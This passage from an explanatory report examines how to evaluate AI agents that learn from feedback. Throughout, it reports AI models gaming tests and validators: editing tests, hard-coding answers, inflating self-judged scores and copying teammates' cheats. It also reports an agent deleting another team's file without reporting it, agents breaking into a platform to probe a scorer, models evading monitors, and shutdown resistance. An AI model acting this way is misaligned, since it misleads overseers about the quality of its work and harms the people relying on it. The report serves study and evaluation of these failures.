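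Other revisions changed something the feedback had not criticized. In one AdvancedIF task, the model had to act as an adviser on side jobs and decline unrelated questions. GPT-5.2 answered a question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the feedback pointed out that it should have declined. In each revision, it still answered the question and changed only the side job it recommended.

To measure how often revisions fail to address feedback, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback given before each one. It labelled 44% as meeting every request in the feedback, 34% as meeting some and 22% as meeting none. A second Claude model agreed with 80% of the labels in a sample, but no human checked the labels.

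A revision could make every requested change and still fail by breaking a requirement that the earlier attempt had met. GPT-5.2 reviewed a podcast for ethical problems under 18 requirements, and its five attempts failed four, three, two, one and one of them. The fifth attempt fixed the remaining fault, a generalization about a group of people, but broke a different requirement by offering rewrites of content that the grader expected it to refer to someone else. Such failures were more common on tasks with many requirements than in programming. A purchasing agent could likewise correct an order's date but change its quantity, so an evaluation should recheck the whole order after each retry.

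On the Domain Knowledge Reasoning tasks, the researchers also measured what share of the requirements that a first attempt had failed were met by the best later attempt:

| What the model received before the later attempts | Failed requirements then met |
|---|---|
| Nothing; each attempt started afresh | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the news that they had failed | 34.4% |
| Comments from a critic without the marking criteria | 36.8% |
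| Comments from a critic with the marking criteria | 73.8% |

Independent attempts repaired more than a third of the faults, as many as with the uninformed critic. Without the first row, a developer might credit that critic with the repairs. The informed critic doubled the rate, perhaps because its comments contained information about the marking criteria that the model could not have worked out.

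How the harness stores earlier attempts also affects success on some tasks. Replacing them with a summary lowered success by 14.4 percentage points on a set of medical conversations, 7.2 on research reports and 6.1 on Domain Knowledge Reasoning, but made little difference on AdvancedIF or in programming. The company should therefore test its agent with the compaction settings it plans to use.

### Measuring what experience adds

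Seq@K ends when the model solves the task or runs out of attempts, so it can't show whether a correction helps with the next task. Longer sequences of tasks don't show this on their own either. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 sequences of five professional assignments, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. Agents had one submission per assignment in the first run, while in the second they got feedback on the general area of the fault after a failed submission and could revise their work. Across 17 agents, the median gain in the share of completed assignments was 5.3 percentage points. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, rose from 42.2% to 47.7%.

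Some of the improvement after feedback could come from the extra try alone. Passing an assignment also unlocks another, which gives the agent more chances to score. As *Continual Learning Exam* explains, comparing its two runs measures the combined effect of feedback and a second submission. To measure retained knowledge, the researchers would have to compare the agent with a copy reset before every task.

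Continual Learning Bench, by Asawa and colleagues, makes that comparison. Its *gain* on item t of a sequence is the difference in reward:

gₜ = rₜ(with history) − rₜ(without history)

A hard item lowers both scores, so the difference depends less on difficulty than either score does. To combine different kinds of task, the researchers divide the average gain by the *headroom*, which is the improvement that was still possible:

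normalized gain = (average with history − average without) / (maximum − average without)

The benchmark has 301 items in six domains. The items in each domain share a structure that the agent isn't told about and is unlikely to know from training:

| Domain | Sequence | What the agent can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 19 faults in one codebase | How the code is organized |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans of a frequency band | Which channels belong to transmitters that are temporarily silent |
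| Epidemiology | 20 patient studies | Survival patterns across studies with inconsistent definitions |
| Databases | 40 questions about one database | What its obscure names and units mean |
| Poker | 120 hands against one opponent | The weaknesses in the opponent's strategy |
| Sales | 12 forecasts for furniture stores | How each store's sales grow |

Asawa and colleagues published their results in June 2026. Their public leaderboard in late November had the same 12 systems, with somewhat different scores and no newer models. These are seven of the systems:

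| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain, June paper | Gain, November leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Full history in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% |
| Facts extracted by Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% |
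| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% |

ACE's 8.6% is best compared with the 20.1% that GPT-5.4 reached with its full history, since Sonnet is a different model. ACE still did much worse, and it was the most expensive system in the test. The notepad's score with GPT-5.4 doubled between the paper and Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard, so small differences in rank mean little. The scores also don't cover the models of late 2026, and Anthropic's experiments with the benchmark's database questions suggest that newer Claude models benefit more from their notes.

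A system can have a high gain and still perform poorly if it started from a low level. The paper also reports a normalized reward, which compares every system with GPT-5.4 working from a fresh start. Sonnet with a notepad had a gain of 18.2% but a reward of only 3.5%. With its full history in the context, Sonnet had a reward of 22.3%.

An average over the whole sequence can hide how agents keep early wrong beliefs, so Asawa and colleagues also split the gain at the points where conditions change. *Stability* is the gain on the first item after a change, when the agent can use only its earlier experience. *Plasticity* is the gain on later items, when it has feedback on the new conditions. Sonnet with a notepad had the highest stability. ACE and the full history with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, so their gains came mainly from repeated practice under the same conditions.

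Of the two parts of the gain, stability is closer to transfer, but neither isolates the effect of corrections. For example, an agent doing radio monitoring can improve just by remembering a transmitter that has gone silent, even if no one corrects it.

### Controlling what the agent can reuse

A gain of zero may mean that the agent failed to use its experience, or that the experience contained nothing useful for later tasks. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) separate these cases by controlling how the tasks in a sequence are related. They design some sequences so that later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. In others, which they call naive, they do not ensure that anything is reusable.

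Good and bad memory designs performed similarly on the naive sequences but differed more clearly on the controlled ones. On naive sequences and held-out tasks, memory often produced small gains and sometimes made the agent worse. A company should therefore test with some orders that a correction ought to help with and some that it shouldn't affect. A correct note about LAB-20 has almost no chance to be useful if every test order comes from a different department, while testing only laboratory orders wouldn't show whether the agent charges the office's chairs to LAB-20.

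An evaluation can also compare ways of carrying experience from one task to the next. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 related tasks in each of several professional fields, with feedback after each task. It compared agents that started every task afresh, agents that kept the conversation and feedback, and agents that also wrote reusable instructions called skills. Across two models and three fields, their average scores were 0.469, 0.585 and 0.582 out of 1, respectively. Keeping the conversation and feedback closed about 22% of the gap between the fresh-start score and a perfect score (the normalized gain). Having agents write skills as well did not raise the average score further.

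Skills helped most on tasks whose answers had to match exactly and usually lowered scores on open-ended work, a difference the average doesn't show. On healthcare questions with exact answers, GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 0.321 to 0.857 once it kept the conversation and feedback, and skills did not raise this further. Such a large rise could mean that the model learned what form of answer the grader accepts more than it learned medicine. Guan and colleagues raise this possibility in general, but their comparison doesn't test it.

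*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds a held-out check. Agents had 30 minutes to build each of a series of prediction models, and never saw their scores on a hidden test set. After a quarter of that time, agents that kept their earlier sessions and files were 24.0 points ahead, on a 100-point scale, of agents that started afresh. By the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Experience mostly gave the agents a faster start. Measuring only the final results would have missed this benefit, and stopping early would have exaggerated it.

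The study also tested whether the content of notes matters. Each task began in a fresh session with notes from related tasks, notes from unrelated tasks, or no notes. Compared with unrelated notes, related ones improved the first solution by 2.6 to 5.9 points for three of the four agents reported. They made little difference to the final solution or lowered its score. For two agents, unrelated notes improved the final result about as much as related ones did, perhaps because any notes prompt an agent to work more carefully. If the study had compared related notes only with no notes, the entire improvement would have looked like learning. However, Qin and colleagues ran this experiment on only one series of tasks.

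### A test for the purchasing agent

The company could combine these comparisons in one evaluation. In a hypothetical example, it writes 100 orders and gives its departments new, arbitrary codes. The agent files each order in a fresh session without notes, and the validator accepts 40 of them.

The harness then retries each of the 60 rejected orders twice from the same point, once with the full rejection message and once with only the word "rejected". With the full message, 51 of the 60 pass, bringing the total to 91 of 100. With the single word, 18 pass. The difference between 51 and 18, rather than the total, is the best evidence that the message's content helped.

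In the same sessions, the agent then files new kinds of order, such as a maintenance contract with two dates. Half of the sessions still contain the correction. In the other half, the harness has removed the rejected order, the message and the accepted retry. It removes the retry because the accepted order also shows the correct date.

Finally, the company runs 100 further orders in new sessions, once with the agent's notes and once without. A buyer compares every order with the original request, including the department and the supplier. Neither the agent nor anyone who edits its notes sees the buyer's verdicts, so they serve as the held-out check.

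| Comparison | Success rates | Condition tested |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts, and totals after a retry with the message | 40% and 91% | None, because the agent also had an extra try |
| Retry with the full message, and with only "rejected" | 85% and 30% | Next attempt |
| New kinds of order, with and without the correction in the context | 70% and 42% | Transfer |
| New sessions, with and without notes | 65% and 40% | Persistence |
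| The buyer's verdict on the same new sessions, with and without notes | 37% and 34% | Intended requirement |

The normalized gain from the notes is

(0.65 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25 / 0.60 ≈ 0.42

so the notes provided about 42% of the improvement that was still possible. An agent that improved from 90% to 94.2% would have the same normalized gain, so the company should report the original percentages too.

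The new sessions test persistence and transfer together, because their orders differ from the ones the agent got wrong. If the notes had failed, the company could repeat some of the corrected orders to find out whether persistence or transfer was the problem. It should also run the sessions with notes from an unrelated task. If these raised success from 40% to 44%, only 21 of the 25 points would depend on the content of the agent's own notes.

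Because the weights haven't changed, the agent's success rate in the session without notes should be about the same as on comparable first attempts. A much higher rate would suggest that the correction is reaching the agent some other way, for example through accepted orders in the company's files.

Without notes, the validator accepted 40 orders, of which the buyer approved 34. With notes, the validator accepted 65 and the buyer approved 37. The notes added 25 accepted orders but only three correct ones. The agent may have saved one valid code and used it for every department, as with LAB-20 and the office's chairs.

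With 100 orders in each group, the 25-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 38 points if the company treats the two groups as independent. The three-point difference in the buyer's verdicts could easily be chance. The buyer would need to check about 4,000 orders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

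## Raising the validator's score without improving the work

In the hypothetical test, the validator accepted many more orders when the purchasing agent used its notes, but the buyer accepted hardly any more, so the share of validator-accepted orders that were wrong rose from 15% to 43%. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a score improves but the work doesn't. They have mostly studied it in training, where the weights change. In the case of *in-context reward hacking*, the weights stay fixed, and the score from an imperfect judge rises within the context while the real quality stays level or falls.

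### How retries drift toward whatever passes

Suppose the company opens a canteen and forgets to give it a department code. The canteen asks for 30 serving trays, and the agent enters the code CANTEEN. The validator rejects the order and lists the three valid codes, none of which is right for the canteen. The agent tries FAC-10, the validator accepts it, and the facilities department pays for the trays. Later, the canteen asks for napkins. The accepted tray order is still in the context, so the agent enters FAC-10 at the first attempt. The canteen's first-attempt acceptance rate has risen from zero to 100%, but both orders have gone to the wrong account.

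This can happen without the agent intending to deceive. The harness asks for a new attempt only after a rejection, and each new attempt responds to the reason for that rejection, so the agent moves toward orders that the validator accepts. Where the validator's rules differ from the company's, some of those orders will be wrong. A mistake that the validator misses, such as the stationer on the glove order, passes unchanged from one version to the next. Once the validator accepts the order, the agent can also copy the mistake into later orders.

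Extra attempts let more wrong orders through even if the feedback has no effect on the agent. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability c, wrong but accepted with probability w, and otherwise rejected. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a wrong order gets through within K attempts is

[w / (c + w)] · [1 − (1 − c − w)^K]

In the test without notes, c was 34% and w was 6%. At those rates, an agent given one attempt at each of 100 orders sends six wrong orders, and an agent given up to five attempts sends about 14. The number of correct orders also rises, from 34 to about 78, so the wrong share of accepted orders stays at 15%. If that share rises with more attempts, the feedback may be changing what the agent writes, or some orders may have no correct answer available, like the canteen's, and remain in the loop after the others have passed.

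An agent may game its validator after several rounds of feedback because the feedback created the tendency, because it revealed one left by training, or only because the agent had more attempts. Comparing the agent with a copy that retries without feedback tests the effect of extra attempts. Counting how often the agent cheats before any feedback shows whether it already had the tendency. Because the weights are fixed, feedback can at most make cheating common in a model that would otherwise almost never do it.

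### Tweets and essays

An early demonstration was *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, February 2024). In its experiment with tweets, a model repeatedly refined its own posts to attract more engagement from simulated readers, and the posts also became more toxic. The score could be accurate about engagement even as the posts got worse in a way it didn't measure.

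Five months later, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a judge's score could also diverge from the quality it was supposed to measure. The study used 23 personal essays from college applications. One copy of a model acted as judge, scoring each essay from 1 to 10 on a written set of criteria and suggesting improvements. Another copy of the same model rewrote the essay, and the two repeated this five times. Then 23 people with a background in the humanities scored the essays by the same criteria. Three people read each version, and nobody read two versions of the same essay.

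When GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged the essays, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores improved steadily only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores either stopped improving after the first rewrite or fell.

The researchers also had a separate copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay without seeing the earlier drafts or comments. Its scores stayed close to the human ones. This rules out the possibility that GPT-3.5 simply overrates this kind of writing. It also makes it less likely that the rewriting exploited a flaw in how GPT-3.5 scores essays, because the separate copy should have the same flaw. More likely, the judge's scores were too high because it had read the conversation.

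The results for shared context support this. Pan and colleagues varied whether each copy could see one previous round or three. The gap between the judge and the human readers appeared when both copies saw the same number of rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. The gap was not statistically significant when the copies saw different numbers of rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that sharing a context leads the two copies to misread the criteria in the same way.

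A validator that is an ordinary program can't drift like this, but a model that judges purchase orders could. A harness could reduce the risk by using a new instance of the model to judge each order.

The problem was milder with GPT-4. Its scores were also inflated, but human scores were rising by the later rounds. Neither model rewrote essays five times without a judge's comments, so the experiment can't show whether the comments or the repeated rewriting lowered the quality.

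### When honest work cannot score well

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) compared repeated feedback with a very large number of separate attempts. They tested four OpenAI models trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, on tasks where a model could earn a high reward only by gaming the task. After each attempt, the harness showed the model its reward. If the reward was too low, the model had to reflect on how to do better and try again, with its earlier attempts and reflections still in the context.

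On one task, GPT-4o mini never found the dishonest strategy in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did in 2% of runs with feedback and reflection. Zero successes in 10,000 attempts suggests a true rate of at most about 0.03%. At that rate, ten separate attempts would succeed in no more than about 0.3% of runs, so extra attempts can't explain the result. The other three models rarely used the strategy in a single attempt (0.2% of the time for GPT-4o), but with reflection the most susceptible model used it 97% of the time. The more capable models found it more often and after fewer rounds. On the most extreme task, though, reflection never led to successful gaming.

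This is the best evidence that a feedback loop can make cheating common in a model that otherwise almost never cheats. However, the loop combined a score with a request to think about improving it, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Because honest work always earned a low reward, the scores may also have taught the models that they had to stop being honest. The canteen's order creates a similar situation, because the validator will never accept an honest entry for it.

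*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used the same kind of conflict to measure cheating by coding agents. It took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written description. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 where the description implies 2. A second version kept the correct test and added a contradictory one. The instructions gave priority to the description, so an agent could pass only by violating them. Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to, and others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from others.

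On real software issues with one altered value, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. With contradictory tests, it cheated in 54%. The researchers then changed the conditions one at a time:

| Change | Agents and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several submissions with feedback, instead of one | Average of all models, software issues | 33% | 38% |
| Strict instructions to stop and report bad tests, instead of loose ones | GPT-5, short programs | 92% | 1% |
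| An option to stop and call for a human | GPT-5, software issues | 54% | 9% |
| The same option | o3, software issues | 49% | 12% |

All four rows use the contradictory tests. Feedback had a much smaller effect than the other changes. The rise from 33% to 38% implies that only about 7% of the agents that did not cheat on their first submission did so later. If each submission had carried an independent 33% chance of cheating, nearly every agent would have cheated within the ten submissions allowed. Most of the cheating came from combinations of model and task that produced it on the first submission.

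Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents are more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. The five-point difference could also come from the extra submissions, since no agent had several submissions without feedback. The effect of feedback could also be larger than five points, because agents with a single submission could read the tests and had the tools to run them, so they may have discovered the conflict before submitting.

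The option to stop was much less effective for Claude Opus 4.1 than for GPT-5 and o3. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero for the models the researchers tried it with, but it also made them worse at the original, solvable tasks. The purchasing agent doesn't see its validator's code either, but it can learn from the rejection message which department codes will pass.

### Searching longer for a better score

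Besides retrying after an error, many coding systems produce a long series of programs, run the same tests on each, and keep the ones that score best. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied such systems on 30 tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system. Agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined those features without adding requirements to the written specification. The researchers measured the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

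One run shows how selection alone can favor the wrong program. The task was to build a compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run. The agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned prepared answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search chose it because its visible score was higher.

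Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the agent built each feature separately, and the features failed when a hidden test combined them. For example, a database might sort records and join tables correctly but fail when a query required both. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking because the visible score overstates the quality of the work. It is closer to the case of the purchasing agent's uncorrected stationer than to cheating, since the feedback never mentioned the fault.

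Searching for longer did not remove the gap, and widened it in several settings. In an earlier version of the study, which has clearer figures, agents sped up *kernels* (small programs for graphics processors) and were scored on the speed of the kernel by itself. The hidden measure was the speed of training a complete model with the kernel built in. The score improved without a real gain in 26.4% of tasks after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100 steps.

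Part of that increase is almost automatic, because a task can count as reward hacking only once its visible score has improved, and more tasks reach that point as the search continues. All the agents also saw their scores throughout, so the study can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of having more candidates to choose from. That would require a comparison group that wrote the same number of kernels without seeing any scores.

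The researchers tried to reduce reward hacking by asking agents to review their own work for signs of gaming whenever the score improved. The rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernels, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of ten scheduling, packing and similar problems.

Selecting by score doesn't always encourage gaming, however. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the agents' harnesses were rewritten repeatedly, and a numerical grade determined which versions were kept. Later agents gamed a separate set of kernel tasks less often than earlier ones, although the grade didn't measure this behavior. The experiment doesn't identify which rewrites were responsible.

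The results of these studies seem to conflict on whether stronger models game their judges more. GPT-4 gamed its judge less than GPT-3.5 did on the essays, and stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, also found less reward hacking in models that solved more problems. But stronger models gamed their tasks more often in McKee-Reid and colleagues' experiments. The same was generally true in ImpossibleBench, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

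A likely explanation is that a better essay, a working database and a correct program were all possible, and stronger models were more likely to produce them. The other two studies had removed any honest way to score well, so greater ability could only help a model find a dishonest one. If so, the problem may shift to harder tasks as models improve, rather than disappear, a possibility that *EvilGenie* also raises.

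### Cheating rates in late 2026

The models in most of these experiments are now old. More recent rates come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety. It reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

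The rates below come from the tracker and from a news report on it, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
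| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A company's choice of model therefore makes a very large difference, at least on these scenarios. Gray Swan doesn't compare agents that receive repeated feedback with agents that don't, so the rates don't isolate the effect of feedback. A model with a high rate may cheat on its first attempt, before it receives any feedback, and a low rate doesn't rule out gaming a validator after ten rejections.

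Some apparent cheating also depends on how an agent reads its instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that it was taking a test of "your ability" to play chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final report. Hoang then explained that "your ability" meant what the model could work out for itself, and it used the chess program in none of the next five games.

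Hoang concludes that the original instruction was ambiguous, since a model trained to use tools might count them as part of its ability. The definition could also have worked as a warning, like the strict instructions in ImpossibleBench. Either way, a few sentences produced the change, without any rejected attempts. The purchasing agent's instructions are just as ambiguous if they ask for "a valid department code" without saying that the code should belong to whoever placed the order.

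### Cheating before the first rejection

Agents can cheat before they receive any feedback. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents in total. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When they knew that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had received a rejection or the record contained any examples.

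Seeing a teammate's accepted cheat had a much larger effect, with 94% of agents then cheating. When Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, nearly every agent copied it when it was labeled as accepted, and most still copied it when it was labeled as rejected. In a test where an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A rejection therefore discourages copying somewhat, but it doesn't cancel the effect of having the cheat in the context. Gumaan found something similar in small models, where the text of a failed call influenced the next attempt more than the error message did.

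The cheating also carried over when Vaid gave agents a different problem and an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. Seeing an accepted cheat can therefore change behavior on new problems, which many corrections fail to do. The cheats in these experiments came from teammates, so the results may not apply to an agent that reads about its own rejected attempt.

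*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) compared single attempts with repeated feedback more directly. One agent planned a program and another wrote it, and the tests had known loopholes. The coding agent either had one attempt or could revise its program after reading the test results. When the plan came from an ordinary model, each of the 13 coding models used the loopholes at a rate of at most 1%, with or without feedback.

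The researchers then used a planner that had learned in earlier training to exploit the loopholes. Its plans led all 13 models to cheat on at least some problems at the first attempt, and all 13 cheated on more when they could revise. A second planner of this kind had little influence. When the researchers held its plan fixed, cheating stayed below 2% even with feedback.

The results with the ordinary planner are good evidence that repeated feedback from flawed tests isn't enough to produce these forms of cheating. They don't rule out other forms, since Hu and colleagues counted only three known methods and left out programs that stored the expected answers. The increase with the first dishonest planner could come from extra attempts, because the researchers counted a problem if any submission for it used one of the three methods.

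The experiments don't support a general claim that feedback creates a tendency to cheat. Agents in Vaid's experiments and in ImpossibleBench often cheated without repeated rejections, which suggests that the tendency was already there after training. Extra attempts can't be the whole explanation either, given McKee-Reid and colleagues' 10,000 failures. Feedback seems to matter most when it leaves the agent with no honest way to pass, or when the context already contains a way to cheat.

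The canteen's order meets the first of these conditions, and the rejection message makes matters worse by showing the agent codes that will pass. An agent that had never seen the company's codes would be unlikely to guess FAC-10, even with many attempts. The company could check this by filing canteen orders with the full message, with only the word "rejected", and with no feedback, allowing the same number of attempts each time. It should also try a message that lets the agent report a missing code. If the wrong charges mostly disappear in that version, the agent was choosing a false code because it had no way to report that the right one was missing.

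## Objectives the validator does not check

The canteen's trays passed the validator and went to the wrong account. If the agent made such mistakes only where nobody was checking, the company could see excellent results from its validator for months without noticing. The argument that feedback leads to this outcome has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The validator tests less than the company wants.
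2. Retries favor whatever passes the validator.
3. The agent works out what the validator tests.
4. The agent keeps this knowledge or applies it to other tasks.
5. The agent therefore does what the company wants where the validator checks, and something else elsewhere.

An incomplete validator and repeated attempts are enough to explain the trays. To show that the agent behaves differently depending on whether a check applies, the company would also need evidence that the agent understands the validator and retains that understanding.

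### How well each step holds up

Validators often test less than their builders intended. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) describes two programs that checked records of agents' work. In a valid record, every tool call has one result and every result has one call. Both programs checked for calls without results, but neither checked for results without calls. Other requirements are hard to turn into a program. In the harness described in *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026), a validator can block an agent's work only if it applies a stated requirement and always gives the same answer for the same files. Requirements without such a validator, which would probably include "Choose a supplier that suits the laboratory", remain advice or stay unresolved.

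In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how often such gaps let an agent cheat. They told three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, without showing the models the validators' code. On 409 of the tasks (22%), at least one model passed without doing the work.

Those models were following instructions to cheat, though, and an incomplete validator does no harm if the agent meets the unchecked requirements anyway. The purchasing validator never checked the quantity of gloves, but the agent still ordered the required 40 boxes. A validator can also be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes one, written by Qwen3.7 Plus, that passed the model's own tests but rejected four of nine correct cases, all of which omitted a value that the specification made optional. An agent that learned from these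 rejections would learn to treat the value as required.

The second premise is true almost by definition, because the loop ends when the validator accepts something. The experiments on in-context reward hacking show that quality can fall behind the score as a result. But the validator accepts correct work too, so selecting by score can also help. Zhao and colleagues compared search methods and found no consistent pattern. With the coding agent Codex, the method that always kept the best-scoring program so far produced the largest gap between scores on visible and hidden tests, but with another agent, OpenCode, a method that explored several branches did.

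Some evidence suggests that agents investigate their own scoring. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, concludes that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answers. The incident did not test rejection messages, so it can't show that they cause this behavior. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) found that models can adapt to a monitor from its earlier verdicts.

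Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even when someone else wants the opposite. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leaders prefer the alternative. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then calculated

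grader gap = rate of style A (grader prefers A, leaders prefer B) − rate of style A (grader prefers B, leaders prefer A)

If the first copy used style A in 80% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap would be 60 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the leaders would have a negative gap. The researchers measured this gap in several versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero.

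This is good evidence that a model can act on beliefs about its grader. However, both the tendency and the beliefs came from a long period of training, so the experiment doesn't show that a few rejection messages could have the same effect. An agent can also exploit a check without understanding it. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that skips difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about how its work is scored.

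Agents could keep knowledge of the validator in the same notes that preserve other corrections. A note such as "Use FAC-10 for the canteen" is short, specific and easy to follow. This knowledge could also carry over to new problems, as cheating did after Vaid's agents saw a cheat accepted. The main reason for doubt is that agents often fail to save, retrieve or apply corrections, and it isn't clear why they would handle knowledge of a validator any better. Anyone who read the file would also see the note about FAC-10. A direct test would follow an agent from its rejection messages, through its notes, to a task with no check. Researchers have mostly studied these stages separately.

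Two results support the conclusion. In one of Højmark and colleagues' tests, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. Whether the model believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task affected behavior much more in the late version of o3 than in the early version.

The other result comes from Zhao and colleagues, who gave agents additional visible tests that, like the hidden ones, combined several features. On a database task, the gap between visible and hidden test results fell from 35 percentage points to 9, so the agent could meet much of the requirement but hadn't done so until a visible test covered it. That fits the worry, but the agent may instead have overlooked its faults until a visible test failed. The same change on a compiler task widened the gap by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to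 satisfy all the tests at once.

### Three explanations for the canteen's order

The accounts show only that the facilities department paid for the canteen's trays. At least three explanations fit:

- **Nobody told the agent the requirement.** Its instructions asked for a valid department code, and FAC-10 is valid.
- **The agent exploited the check.** It knew that the canteen should pay, but entered FAC-10 because the validator would accept it.
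- **The agent pursued another aim.** For example, it may have been trying to keep every department within its budget, and facilities had the most money left.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two ways a model can end up with the wrong goal. In *goal misspecification*, a developer or user gives the model an imperfect version of the intended goal. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the model draws the wrong lesson from its training. In one example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, so going to that place and collecting the coin looked identical during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

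The company can use the same approach and change the situation so that the explanations predict different orders:

| Change | If nobody had stated the requirement | If the agent exploited the check | If the agent was protecting budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that whoever places an order must pay | It stops using FAC-10 | It keeps using FAC-10 | It keeps using FAC-10 |
| Add a code for the canteen to the list | It uses the new code | It uses the new code | It keeps using FAC-10 |
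| Give the laboratory the most money | No change | No change | It switches to LAB-20 |

The agent's first attempt is some evidence against the budget explanation, because it entered CANTEEN. An agent protecting the canteen's budget would probably have named another department from the start.

*Model Incrimination* recommends a similar procedure, because a worrying action can come from mere confusion. Investigators first read the model's reasoning for possible explanations, then change the environment to test them, since the reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused the action.

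An instruction alone can sometimes remove behavior that looked like a separate aim. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down during a task. The resistance disappeared when researchers told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Resistance depended on how strong and clear the instruction was, but it also differed substantially between models, so an explanation that holds for one model may not hold for another. Even if the purchasing agent stops using FAC-10 after a clearer instruction, it might have had another aim and given it up when told to.

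In other cases, the agent did know the requirement. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents recognized that they were violating a constraint and continued anyway. This rules out ignorance of the constraint, but by itself doesn't show whether the agents were pursuing a higher score or something else.

The agent may also have made an ordinary mistake. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking. It counts a program as reward hacking only if the program copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers that work only for them. Under this definition, most of the programs in Zhao and colleagues' study whose features worked separately but failed together would probably count as ordinary errors.

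### Messages that help repair and reveal the test

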